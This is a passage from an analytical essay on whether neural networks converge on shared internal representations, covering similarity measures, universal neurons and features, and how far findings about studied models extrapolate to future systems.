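Huh and colleagues proved convergence for an idealised world in which every picture and every sentence corresponds to exactly one event, and models learn to distinguish pairs of inputs that occur close together from random pairs. In the best such model, the similarity of two inputs equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance predicts. If two events occur together four times as often as chance predicts, that logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39, both for pictures of them and for sentences about them. But Huh and colleagues acknowledge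 that real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. For example, a photograph probably couldn't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Huh and colleagues' main experiment used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured how similarly the two kinds of model represented them. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of the vision models. But the highest similarity score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether that is a strong or a poor match.

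### Two measures that can disagree

Researchers cannot compare the activations of two models number by number, since the models may have different numbers of units and even networks with the same features can differ by a rotation. They compare the relations between inputs instead. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all of these relations at once. For inputs i and j, let K(i, j) be the sum over units of the activation on i times the activation on j, after subtracting each unit's average. For models A and B,

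CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²)

where each sum covers all pairs of inputs. The result lies between 0 and 1. CKA is a global measure, because it depends on how the model arranges distant inputs as well as close ones.

Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which is a local measure. For each input, it compares the k closest inputs in model A with the k closest in model B and calculates the share that appears in both lists. The overlap is the average of this share over all inputs. With k = 10, a score of 0.16 means that the models agree on an average of 1.6 of an input's ten neighbours. Two unrelated models would agree on about 0.1 neighbours per input.

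Eight inputs are enough to make the measures disagree. Suppose that three models represent each input by a single number:

| Inputs | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 10, 0 |
| Apple, pear | 10, 11 | 30, 31 | 11, 1 |
| Car, bus | 20, 21 | 0, 1 | 30, 20 |
| Piano, violin | 30, 31 | 20, 21 | 31, 21 |

When each model represents an input with one number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' numbers. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in models A and B, so their overlap for k = 1 is 1. But the four pairs are in a different order in B, and the CKA of A and B is almost exactly 0. Model C has a similar broad layout to A, with animals and fruit at one end and vehicles and instruments at the other, so the CKA of A and C is 0.64. But in C the cat's nearest neighbour is the apple and the dog's is the pear. No input has the same nearest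 neighbour in A and C, so their overlap is 0.

### What inflates the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of the apparent convergence comes from how people measure it. They presented this work from EPFL in Lausanne at the machine learning conference ICML. According to Brbić, quoted in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, they started by asking why two random, untrained models should get a similarity above zero at all.

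Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so their similarity scores would rise even if they had nothing more in common. Width matters because if two unrelated models represent n inputs by d numbers each, their expected CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n. In the Wikipedia experiment d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the effect could be large. Depth matters because nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers allow 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance results will tend to be above the highest of 144.

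To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they take the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. For a raw score s, the calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small pair of models has a raw score of 0.25 and a τ of 0.10, and a large pair has a raw score of 0.40 and a τ of 0.28. Both calibrated scores are 0.17, so the larger models are no more alike than the smaller ones.

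Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the language models' ability:

| Measure | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Calibration makes little difference to neighbour overlap because the chance level of overlap is k/(n − 1), regardless of model width. The models converged on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far away those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the "Aristotelian representation hypothesis", that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same distances between all inputs would also have the same neighbours.

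### Replies and further doubts

Brbić told EPFL that the MIT group's response was "very constructive". In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, the Platonic paper's senior author, defended the search for what models share, arguing that common features explain more than differences do. He also accepted that the issue is far from settled. The more technical replies come from other groups.

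*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once, because CKA is global and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores them. The paper used a global measure that also ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The links in two models' trees increasingly coincided as models got larger, even after calibration. When the links also had to have similar lengths, the trend flattened. On this evidence, models converge globally on which inputs belong together.

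This defence is weaker than it looks, because most of the agreement between the trees is the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues had already accepted. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared.

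Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the calibration. The threshold τ is set by the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair with the best real score, so a layer that played no part in the best match can lower a model's score. When they chose the layers in advance, calibrated CKA still rose with model size in all four families of language models they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The neighbour trend is also somewhat uncertain. In one family, scaling the activations differently changed the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92.

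A more basic doubt is that the test may use too few pictures. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, note that with only 1,024 pictures, two models can pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer to choose. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with one about the same make of car. When they increased the collection to 15 million pictures, the overlap between a vision model and a language model for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same type still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When they kept k at about 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. The two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

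Shi and colleagues measured how fast the overlap falls for different kinds of pair. From their median slopes, one can work out what happens when the collection becomes four times as large and k stays the same:

| Models compared | Change in overlap |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M with another seed | −1% |
| Two vision models | −25% |
| A vision model and a language model | −55% |
| Unrelated models | −75% |

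So models that differ only in their seeds agree down to fine detail, and agreement becomes coarser as models have less in common.

The trend with capability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia experiment with 55 language models, including many released after the original study. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' agreement with vision less accurately than guessing their average would. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction. As language models become more capable, their representations of captions may become more like a vision model's only up to a point, at least when the vision model stays the same.

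### Universal neurons and features

Two models can represent the same inputs as neighbours without having any matching parts. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. They chose this as the most favourable case because they expected models with different training data or architectures to match less well.

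"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compared five versions of each model, trained from different random seeds. It correlated the activations of every neuron in one version with those of every neuron in each of the others, over 100 million tokens. The best of tens of thousands of correlations will be fairly high by chance, so the paper repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, and subtracted the best correlation found there. It counted a neuron as universal if the difference, averaged over the other four versions, was above 0.5. The universal neurons made up 4.16% of GPT-2 small, 1.23% of GPT-2 medium and 1.26% of Pythia-160M. Many had a clear function, such as responding to a particular letter or to a comma just before the current token.

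Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using much the same method on 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons grew from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The percentage depends heavily on the threshold, and there is no principled way to choose it. At 300,000 steps, the share is 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

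Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' outputs to zero. Doing this to the universal neurons changed the models' predictions much more than doing it to all the others, although the others outnumber them by about 16 to 1. This suggests that the universal neurons matter out of proportion to their number. But the contrast is large enough to be worth checking with a gentler intervention, because setting many neurons to zero at once can put a model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

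Low percentages for neurons do not rule out shared features, because a feature is often a direction that involves many neurons, and one neuron often takes part in several unrelated features. Researchers can separate them with sparse autoencoders, like those in the rotation experiments. In symbols, an autoencoder turns activations x into features h and a reconstruction x̂:

h = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = W′h

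Here σ is a nonlinear function, and W, b and W′ are learned. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while keeping most entries of h at zero. One autoencoder for Pythia-70m has 32,768 features for 512 activations. Because only a few features can be active at a time, each tends to respond to one recognisable concept.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoder features to compare models of different sizes and versions within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most with its own. They then tested whether the paired features had similar relations to one another in both models, for example whether two features close together in one model had partners close together in the other.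 In the middle layers, the similarity was high and well above that of randomly paired features.

The result applies only to features that have a good match. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, and kept a pair only if the two features shared a keyword among the tokens that activated them most. This is reasonable for studying how matching features are arranged, but the high scores don't measure what share of all features match.

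That share is hard to measure because the autoencoder adds variation of its own. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds on the same part of one model, Llama 3 8B. Of about 131,000 features, the autoencoders had only 30% in common. The language model was identical each time, so the other 70% cannot reflect any difference between models. Some autoencoder designs were more stable across seeds than others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses. Comparisons of features therefore need the same check on the method as comparisons of circuits do.

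### Universal dimensions in vision networks

In May 2026, Mahner, Lam and colleagues published *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, which compares how 162 vision models represent 22,248 photographs of objects, without relying on individual neurons or autoencoders. For each model, they calculated how similar every pair of photographs was in the layer before the output, then broke the resulting table down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more. One dimension might give high scores to animals, and another to red things.

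They then matched the dimensions of every two models one to one, choosing the assignment with the best total fit. A dimension's universality score is its average fit with its partners in the other 161 models, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. Scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the method on the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions reached only 64% of the highest score that could be expected.

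Universal dimensions were much easier to interpret. Volunteers looked at the photographs with the highest scores on a dimension and judged whether they had anything in common. They found no pattern for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by the kind of object they showed. Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgments of which objects are alike (0.76).

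To explain universality, Mahner and colleagues compared groups of models that differed in one aspect of how they were built. Among 64 models trained on the same labelled photographs, architecture made no significant difference. Training on a larger collection of photographs made no significant difference either. Universality was also practically uncorrelated with model size (0.08) and with accuracy at classifying photographs (−0.04). They conclude that none of these factors alone explains universality.

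The lack of a relation between accuracy and similarity counts against the claim that more capable models represent inputs more alike. Huh and colleagues, however, had found that among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks also agreed more on which inputs were neighbours. The two studies measured capability and similarity differently, so the trend may hold only for some combinations of measures.

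The other negative results are less conclusive. Some groups were small, so real differences may have gone undetected. The results are compatible, for instance, with architecture explaining anywhere from none to 29% of the variation. Two comparisons also show that training conditions matter when they differ enough. Among networks with the same architecture and data, the task had a strong effect, and recognising objects or scenes led to more universal dimensions than tasks such as removing noise. A model trained only on faces had a universality of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for similar models trained on varied objects. It is safer to conclude that universality varies little across the conditions that developers of general-purpose vision models usually choose.

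### The common-cause objection

If universality holds mainly within the range of usual choices, those choices may be what produces it. We can set out this objection as an argument:

1. The models that researchers compare share much of their data, their architectures and their developers' methods.
2. Sharing these things would make models alike even if other data, architectures and methods led to quite different representations.
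3. We should therefore expect today's models to agree whether or not training leads to the same representations more generally.
4. An observation that we should expect equally on either hypothesis is not evidence for one of them over the other.

The conclusion is that agreement among today's models is not evidence about models trained in other ways. The agreement would be like the correlation between a barometer's reading and a storm, which disappears when someone holds the needle in place.

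The first premise is clearly true of language models, most of which learn from similar collections of web pages. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data would also lead one to expect the category-level agreement between vision and language models. Huh and colleagues themselves mention a "sociological bias" among researchers, who prefer systems that resemble people and designs that suit the available hardware. The Wikipedia pictures add to the problem because they and their captions contain very similar information by design, according to Alexei Efros, a co-author of Koepke's who has advised three of the four MIT authors and who spoke to Quanta.

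The second premise is true for some kinds of similarity and false for others. The GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared differed only in their seeds, yet about 95% or more of their neurons had no close match, so the same conditions evidently do not guarantee the same neurons. In Pythia models with different seeds, however, the neighbours of each representation matched down to fine detail.

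The third premise goes too far. Quanta describes a scale on which agreement between models is the weakest evidence for convergence when they have the same data, stronger when their datasets differ, and strongest when their types of data differ. The less two models have in common, the less a common cause would lead us to expect them to agree. Neighbour overlap between vision and language models is well above chance, which favours some more general convergence. But this agreement is much coarser than that between models of the same type, as we would expect if the objection were right.

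Philosophers have raised a related worry about the word "reality". *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that the reported alignment may partly come from spurious correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the end point Huh and colleagues describe is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. Both objections may be right without affecting whether the agreement is lawlike. To judge that, we need to know what the agreement depends on and whether it would continue if that changed.

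This suggests a reply to the common-cause objection. Even if models agree only because they learn from similar data, there may be a conditional law that data with certain statistics lead models to arrange inputs in a certain way. Galileo's law of free fall depends on the mass of the Earth, but people don't call it an accident for that reason. The circle of the months is an example of such a conditional law, since Karkada and colleagues could predict it from word statistics.

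The strength of this reply depends on why the models agree. If they agree because they were trained on the same documents, training on other documents would produce a different result, and the regularity would be closer to Brandon's frozen accidents. If they agree because any large body of human writing has much the same statistics, the regularity should also hold for documents that no existing model was trained on. The agreement could also come from standard methods, such as a common objective, in which case it would persist even if the statistics changed.

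### Separating the explanations

Researchers could test these possibilities by training models from scratch and changing one factor at a time. They would need several seeds for each condition, layers chosen in advance, and scores calibrated against shuffled inputs. For each change, the explanations predict whether the new models will agree with the old ones as well as before:

| Change in training | Shared documents | Shared statistics | Shared methods |
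|---|---|---|---|
| Different documents of the same kind | Less agreement | No change | No change |
| Artificial text or images with different statistics | Less agreement | Less agreement | No change |
| Different architecture and objective | No change | No change | Less agreement |

The explanations can also be partly true together, in which case the size of each drop would show how much each factor contributes.

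Some studies cover parts of this table. Huh and colleagues cite Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who joined the early layers of a network trained on one collection of photographs to the later layers of a network trained on another, with a simple learned layer in between. The combined network still performed well, so the representations did not depend on which photographs the networks were trained on.

Mahner and colleagues compared seven models that had the same architecture and the same objective, matching images with captions, but were trained on different web-scale datasets. The models' universality scores varied less than those of seven models picked at random. This comparison nearly matches the first row of the table, but the datasets may share many images. The scores also measure how much each model has in common with all 162 models, so two models with equal scores could still differ from each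 other.

Shi and colleagues separate the effects of data and training method most cleanly, although only in a toy network. They trained linear autoencoders, which compress and rebuild their inputs without any nonlinear function, and gave each run its own random sample of data. With an ordinary training procedure close to infinitely small steps, none of 48 pairs of runs met a strict standard of agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however large the samples were. When they added weight decay, the runs agreed reliably once each had at least 4,096 examples. The runs could therefore agree without sharing any data, provided the training method was suitable. In Ziyin and Chuang's deep linear networks, however, weight decay broke the alignment, so whether a setting helps or hinders agreement can depend on the rest of the training regime.

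The second row is the hardest to fill because it requires data that has different statistics but is still rich enough to train a capable model. Karkada and colleagues changed the statistics only for the names of the months, and tested the effect on word embeddings rather than a full language model.

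## What the regularities allow one to predict about future systems

If today's models agree because their training data have similar statistics, a model trained on very different data may not agree with them. Anyone who uses a regularity to predict the inside of a future system therefore needs a reason to expect that system to resemble the ones people have examined. Written out in full, the inference has four premises:

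1. All the examined networks, or nearly all, have mechanism M.
2. These networks are a representative sample of a reference class, meaning the population of networks to which the finding is supposed to apply.
3. The future system will belong to that class.
4. The causes that produced M in the class will still operate when someone trains the future system, and nothing will cancel their effect.

If all four are true, the future system will probably have M. Researchers usually present evidence for premise 1 and leave the others unstated. Trott points out that nobody has a clear idea of what a representative sample of language models would be, so researchers struggle to specify a population or justify their choice of models. They tend to study models that have public weights and are small enough to run. Cognitive science has had a similar problem, because many of its findings about "people" come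 from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries.

### Choosing a reference class

The third premise is difficult because every system belongs to many classes. The Victorian logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance*. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, so the two statistics support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

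A language model released in 2027 might belong to several classes at once. It might be a transformer, a model trained partly on AI-written text, and a mixture-of-experts model, in which a learned "router" sends each token to a few of many blocks of units. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This does not help much with the largest models, because their narrow classes contain hardly any networks that people have trained from several seeds and examined, and the classes with good statistics consist mostly of small models.

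The choice of class also affects the fourth premise. If the class is "large language models", it is easy to tell whether a new system belongs, but the causes of M may have changed since people examined earlier members. If the class is "networks whose training makes M useful and easy to learn", the causes operate by definition, but it is much harder to tell whether a new system belongs.

Daniel Steel discussed a similar difficulty in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. Toxicologists who give a chemical to rats want to know what it does to people. To use the rats as evidence, they need to know that rats and people are alike in the relevant ways, but if they already knew that much about people, they would hardly need the rats. Steel called this the extrapolator's circle. His solution was to work out the steps by which the chemical affects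 rats, then compare rats and people only at the steps where they are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, causes liver cancer in rats much more readily than in mice. The difference depends largely on how the liver processes the poison, which researchers can also study in human tissue.

This approach suits neural networks quite well, because one can check some of the steps before training. For example, induction heads form when text repeats itself reliably enough, and the usual circuit needs an earlier layer that can pass on the identity of the previous token. A developer can measure the repetition in a dataset and check the architecture in advance. Outsiders can seldom do this for the largest models, since companies publish few details of their data or architecture. The approach also covers only the steps that researchers know about.

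### What 36 networks can show

Suppose that someone looks for a mechanism in 36 networks, nine seeds at each of four sizes (the design of Trott's study), and finds it in all of them. Let q be the probability that the mechanism fails to form. If the 36 results are independent, the probability of 36 successes is (1 − q)³⁶. This is at least 5% only if q is no greater than

1 − 0.05^(1/36) ≈ 0.08

So the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 8%.

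But the results may not be independent, because networks of the same size share their width, their number of layers and many training settings. If one seed succeeds, the others of that size may be very likely to succeed too. Suppose that the results for two seeds of the same size have a correlation of 0.9. The nine seeds then count for about as much as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1

independent networks. The four sizes together make an effective sample of about 4.4, and the limit rises to nearly 50%. The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, and nobody could estimate it from these results, because 36 successes contain no variation to measure.

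| Assumption | Effective sample | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 results are independent | 36 | 8% |
| Results within a size have a correlation of 0.9 | 4.4 | About 50% |
| Seeds of the same size always agree | 4 | 53% |
| The question is about a new dataset | 1 | 95% |

Even 1,000 seeds at each size, with the same correlation, would lower the limit only from 49.5% to 49.0%. Training one seed at each of 36 sizes would bring it back to 8%, provided that the sizes were independent of one another. Researchers with a fixed number of runs should therefore vary whatever is likely to differ in the systems they want to predict.

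The last row of the table reflects that all 36 networks learned from the same dataset. For predicting what happens with a new dataset, they count as a sample of one, and one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Even this limit assumes that the original dataset is a random draw from a population that includes the new one.

No figure of this kind applies to networks trained in a way that falls outside the reference class. If none of the 36 networks was trained with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, then the mechanism could appear in all 36 and still disappear in every network that was. A prediction about those networks has to rest on knowledge of what causes the mechanism and what could remove it.

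### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

In autumn 2026, researchers challenged two widely accepted generalisations. One was that single neurons usually mix unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gave this as the reason a neuron is not a natural unit for people to study. Its example from vision was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated ones in the same neurons, which does little harm if they rarely interact.

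In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the original evidence. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which introduced the phenomenon with a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks that no later part of the network reads the car back out of those neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata also found that the neuron for cats and cars simply responds to a V shape that both have in common.

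Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 is easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. They did not mix more unrelated concepts, as they should have if superposition were what made the original layer hard to interpret.

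Cammarata considers the positive and negative activations of a language model's neuron separately and calls each a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures seem to arise as one job expands. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

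Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it active. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

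*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, it kept the most active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen blocks and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. It concluded that most neurons have little influence at any one time, which makes the important activations easier to study.

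This result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Whether larger models are simpler therefore depends on whether one measures the share of neurons or their number. The 7.8% figure for the original model also depends on what one counts. Tigges and colleagues had left a block that processes every token untouched, and the figure rose to about 18% when inneratom-ai included it.

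Part of the old generalisation held only under certain conditions, since the muddle in the last layer of InceptionV1 disappeared with a better architecture. Another part seems to have been a misdescription, because neurons do respond to inputs on unrelated topics, but that doesn't show they do unrelated jobs. If Cammarata is right, superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. That explanation rested heavily on a few striking examples, a very small sample for a claim about neural networks in general.

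The new generalisation needs the same scrutiny. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job and how weak an activation is included. *Media Monitor* also reports objections from Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the companies can tell whether the findings apply to unpublished architectures, although it seems reasonable to expect that some will.

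Networks need not share the same neurons, even if nearly every neuron has one function. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 1% to 4% of neurons in the GPT-2 models and the Pythia model they examined had close counterparts in models trained from different random seeds. "Most neurons have one main function" could therefore be lawlike even though the functions vary from network to network.

### The break in the pretraining trend

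The other challenged generalisation is about pretraining loss, the loss a language model reaches while learning to predict text. Loss measures performance rather than an internal mechanism, so two models with the same loss could work quite differently inside. The case is still instructive because people extrapolated a regularity about trained networks, and we can see how well it held.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. He regards loss as a measure of how well a model compresses data and proposed that developers use it to set common limits on progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures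 use natural logarithms, the three models gave the right token a typical probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data for 13 models. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Someone who extended the old line for ten months from February would have predicted a fall of about 0.02, but the new rate gives 0.13.

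A trend over time can hold only as long as developers keep changing their training regimes at much the same pace, because the date itself is not part of a regime. There is some evidence that OpenAI's pace was uneven. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact.

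The trend may also be partly an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects such an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of its own code, and it changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the published figures do not correct for this change, the losses before and after it are not quite comparable.

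According to gw, the old trend held for its period and failed because its conditions changed. That failure would not refute a scaling law, which is a formula that relates loss to quantities such as computing power and the amount of data. The published curve plots loss against release date, so it alone cannot show whether the relation between loss and computing power has changed. A forecast based on a scaling law would also have required a forecast of what developers would do.

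Predicting capability from pretraining loss also requires an assumption about later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning.

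Measures of capability do not show the same break as the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from the research organisation METR that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, which a loss calculated one token at a time would miss. For open models, Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%. Ivanov was unsure whether this also holds for closed models.

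Predictions also depend on the choice of reference class. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose about twice as fast from 2024 onwards as before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks the trend down by company and finds that the change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models began improving faster, by a similar amount, only in late 2025. Treating "the frontier" as one population in 2024 would therefore have led to a wrong prediction about Anthropic's next model.

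### Existence, timing, position and new objectives

The best-supported predictions are that a function will exist, at least when that function helps with the training task. Trott gives two reasons to expect induction heads to be widespread. Their function is defined in terms of tokens, the units a language model works with, rather than a human concept that researchers brought with them. Copying also directly helps the model predict the next token. Both reasons apply to previous-token heads, so it is fairly safe to predict that the next transformer trained on ordinary text will have previous-token heads. There is much less reason to predict a separate circuit for sarcasm, for example. Trott also cites Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found analogous circuits in models trained on different languages.

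Predictions of timing have good support within one training regime. In Trott's fitted curve, attention to the previous token rises between steps 512 and 2,000, which is about 1.1 to 4.2 billion tokens in the Pythia models, at about 2.1 million tokens per step. All his networks used the same number of tokens per step, so the results do not show whether the timing depends on the number of steps or the number of tokens. For a model that uses four times as many tokens per step, predictions based on steps and on tokens would differ by a factor of four. Predicting the timing in that model requires a formula that includes the batch size, such as the one Aoyama and colleagues found for induction heads.

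Position is harder to predict. The layer of the strongest previous-token head varied between seeds. Trott's results about position also changed in important ways when he instead measured attention as the ratio of a head's attention to the previous token to its attention to the current one, while his results about timing did not. A reasonable prediction would give a probability for each part of the network and would not specify the head's index within a layer.

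Predictions about new objectives have the least support, since nearly all the studies of recurring mechanisms examined networks that had only been pretrained. There is some evidence that later training reuses existing mechanisms. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compared the neurons of further-trained models with those of the original models and found that the new behaviour reused functions from pretraining. It also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, most of which seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

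These results make it more likely that a mechanism from pretraining will still be present after reinforcement learning. They provide little evidence about when the model will use it or what the model will add to it. Researchers often train the models in such tests fairly briefly on a narrow task, whereas developers now use reinforcement learning at large scale on many tasks. A mechanism that copies text might lose some of its influence if copying is rarely rewarded, or it might become part of a longer procedure. Predicting which will happen would require experiments that vary the reward in the way Aoyama and colleagues varied the repetition in text.

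### Is it enough to study each model on its own?

Some researchers see little need for general claims, because what matters in practice is how a particular model works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift of this kind in Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly at fully understanding models by decomposing them into parts. The team now focuses more on uses that can help with safety soon, including investigations of why a model misbehaved. These investigations often depend on what that model was "thinking" when it acted, and knowing what other models tend to do isn't enough to determine that.

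Trott separates this aim, which he calls idiographic, from the nomothetic aim of finding general truths. He accepts that an idiographic study may need only a list of a model's relevant heads. But he thinks mechanistic interpretability is mostly nomothetic, because its researchers study a few models as samples to learn about model behaviour in general. For that purpose, a list of heads is of little use until somebody specifies which part of it should hold in other models.

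Studying models one at a time also requires generalisation. An investigator tries a limited number of prompts and draws conclusions about others, and Trott mentions prompts as another way cases can vary. The investigator also relies on methods tested on other models. And some decisions, such as whether to start a training run, must be made before there is a finished model to examine. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* notes that one original aim of the field was to anticipate safety problems in models not yet built.

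A related objection is that generalisations will be unnecessary if AI agents can examine every new model quickly and cheaply. Tigges and colleagues made some progress towards this with agents that ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

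Good tools would reduce the need to extrapolate from one finished model to another, but they can't examine a model before it exists. Trusting a tool also requires extrapolation, because Tigges and colleagues measured the 95% on one model, and telling relevant passages from random text is easier than telling them from similar passages.

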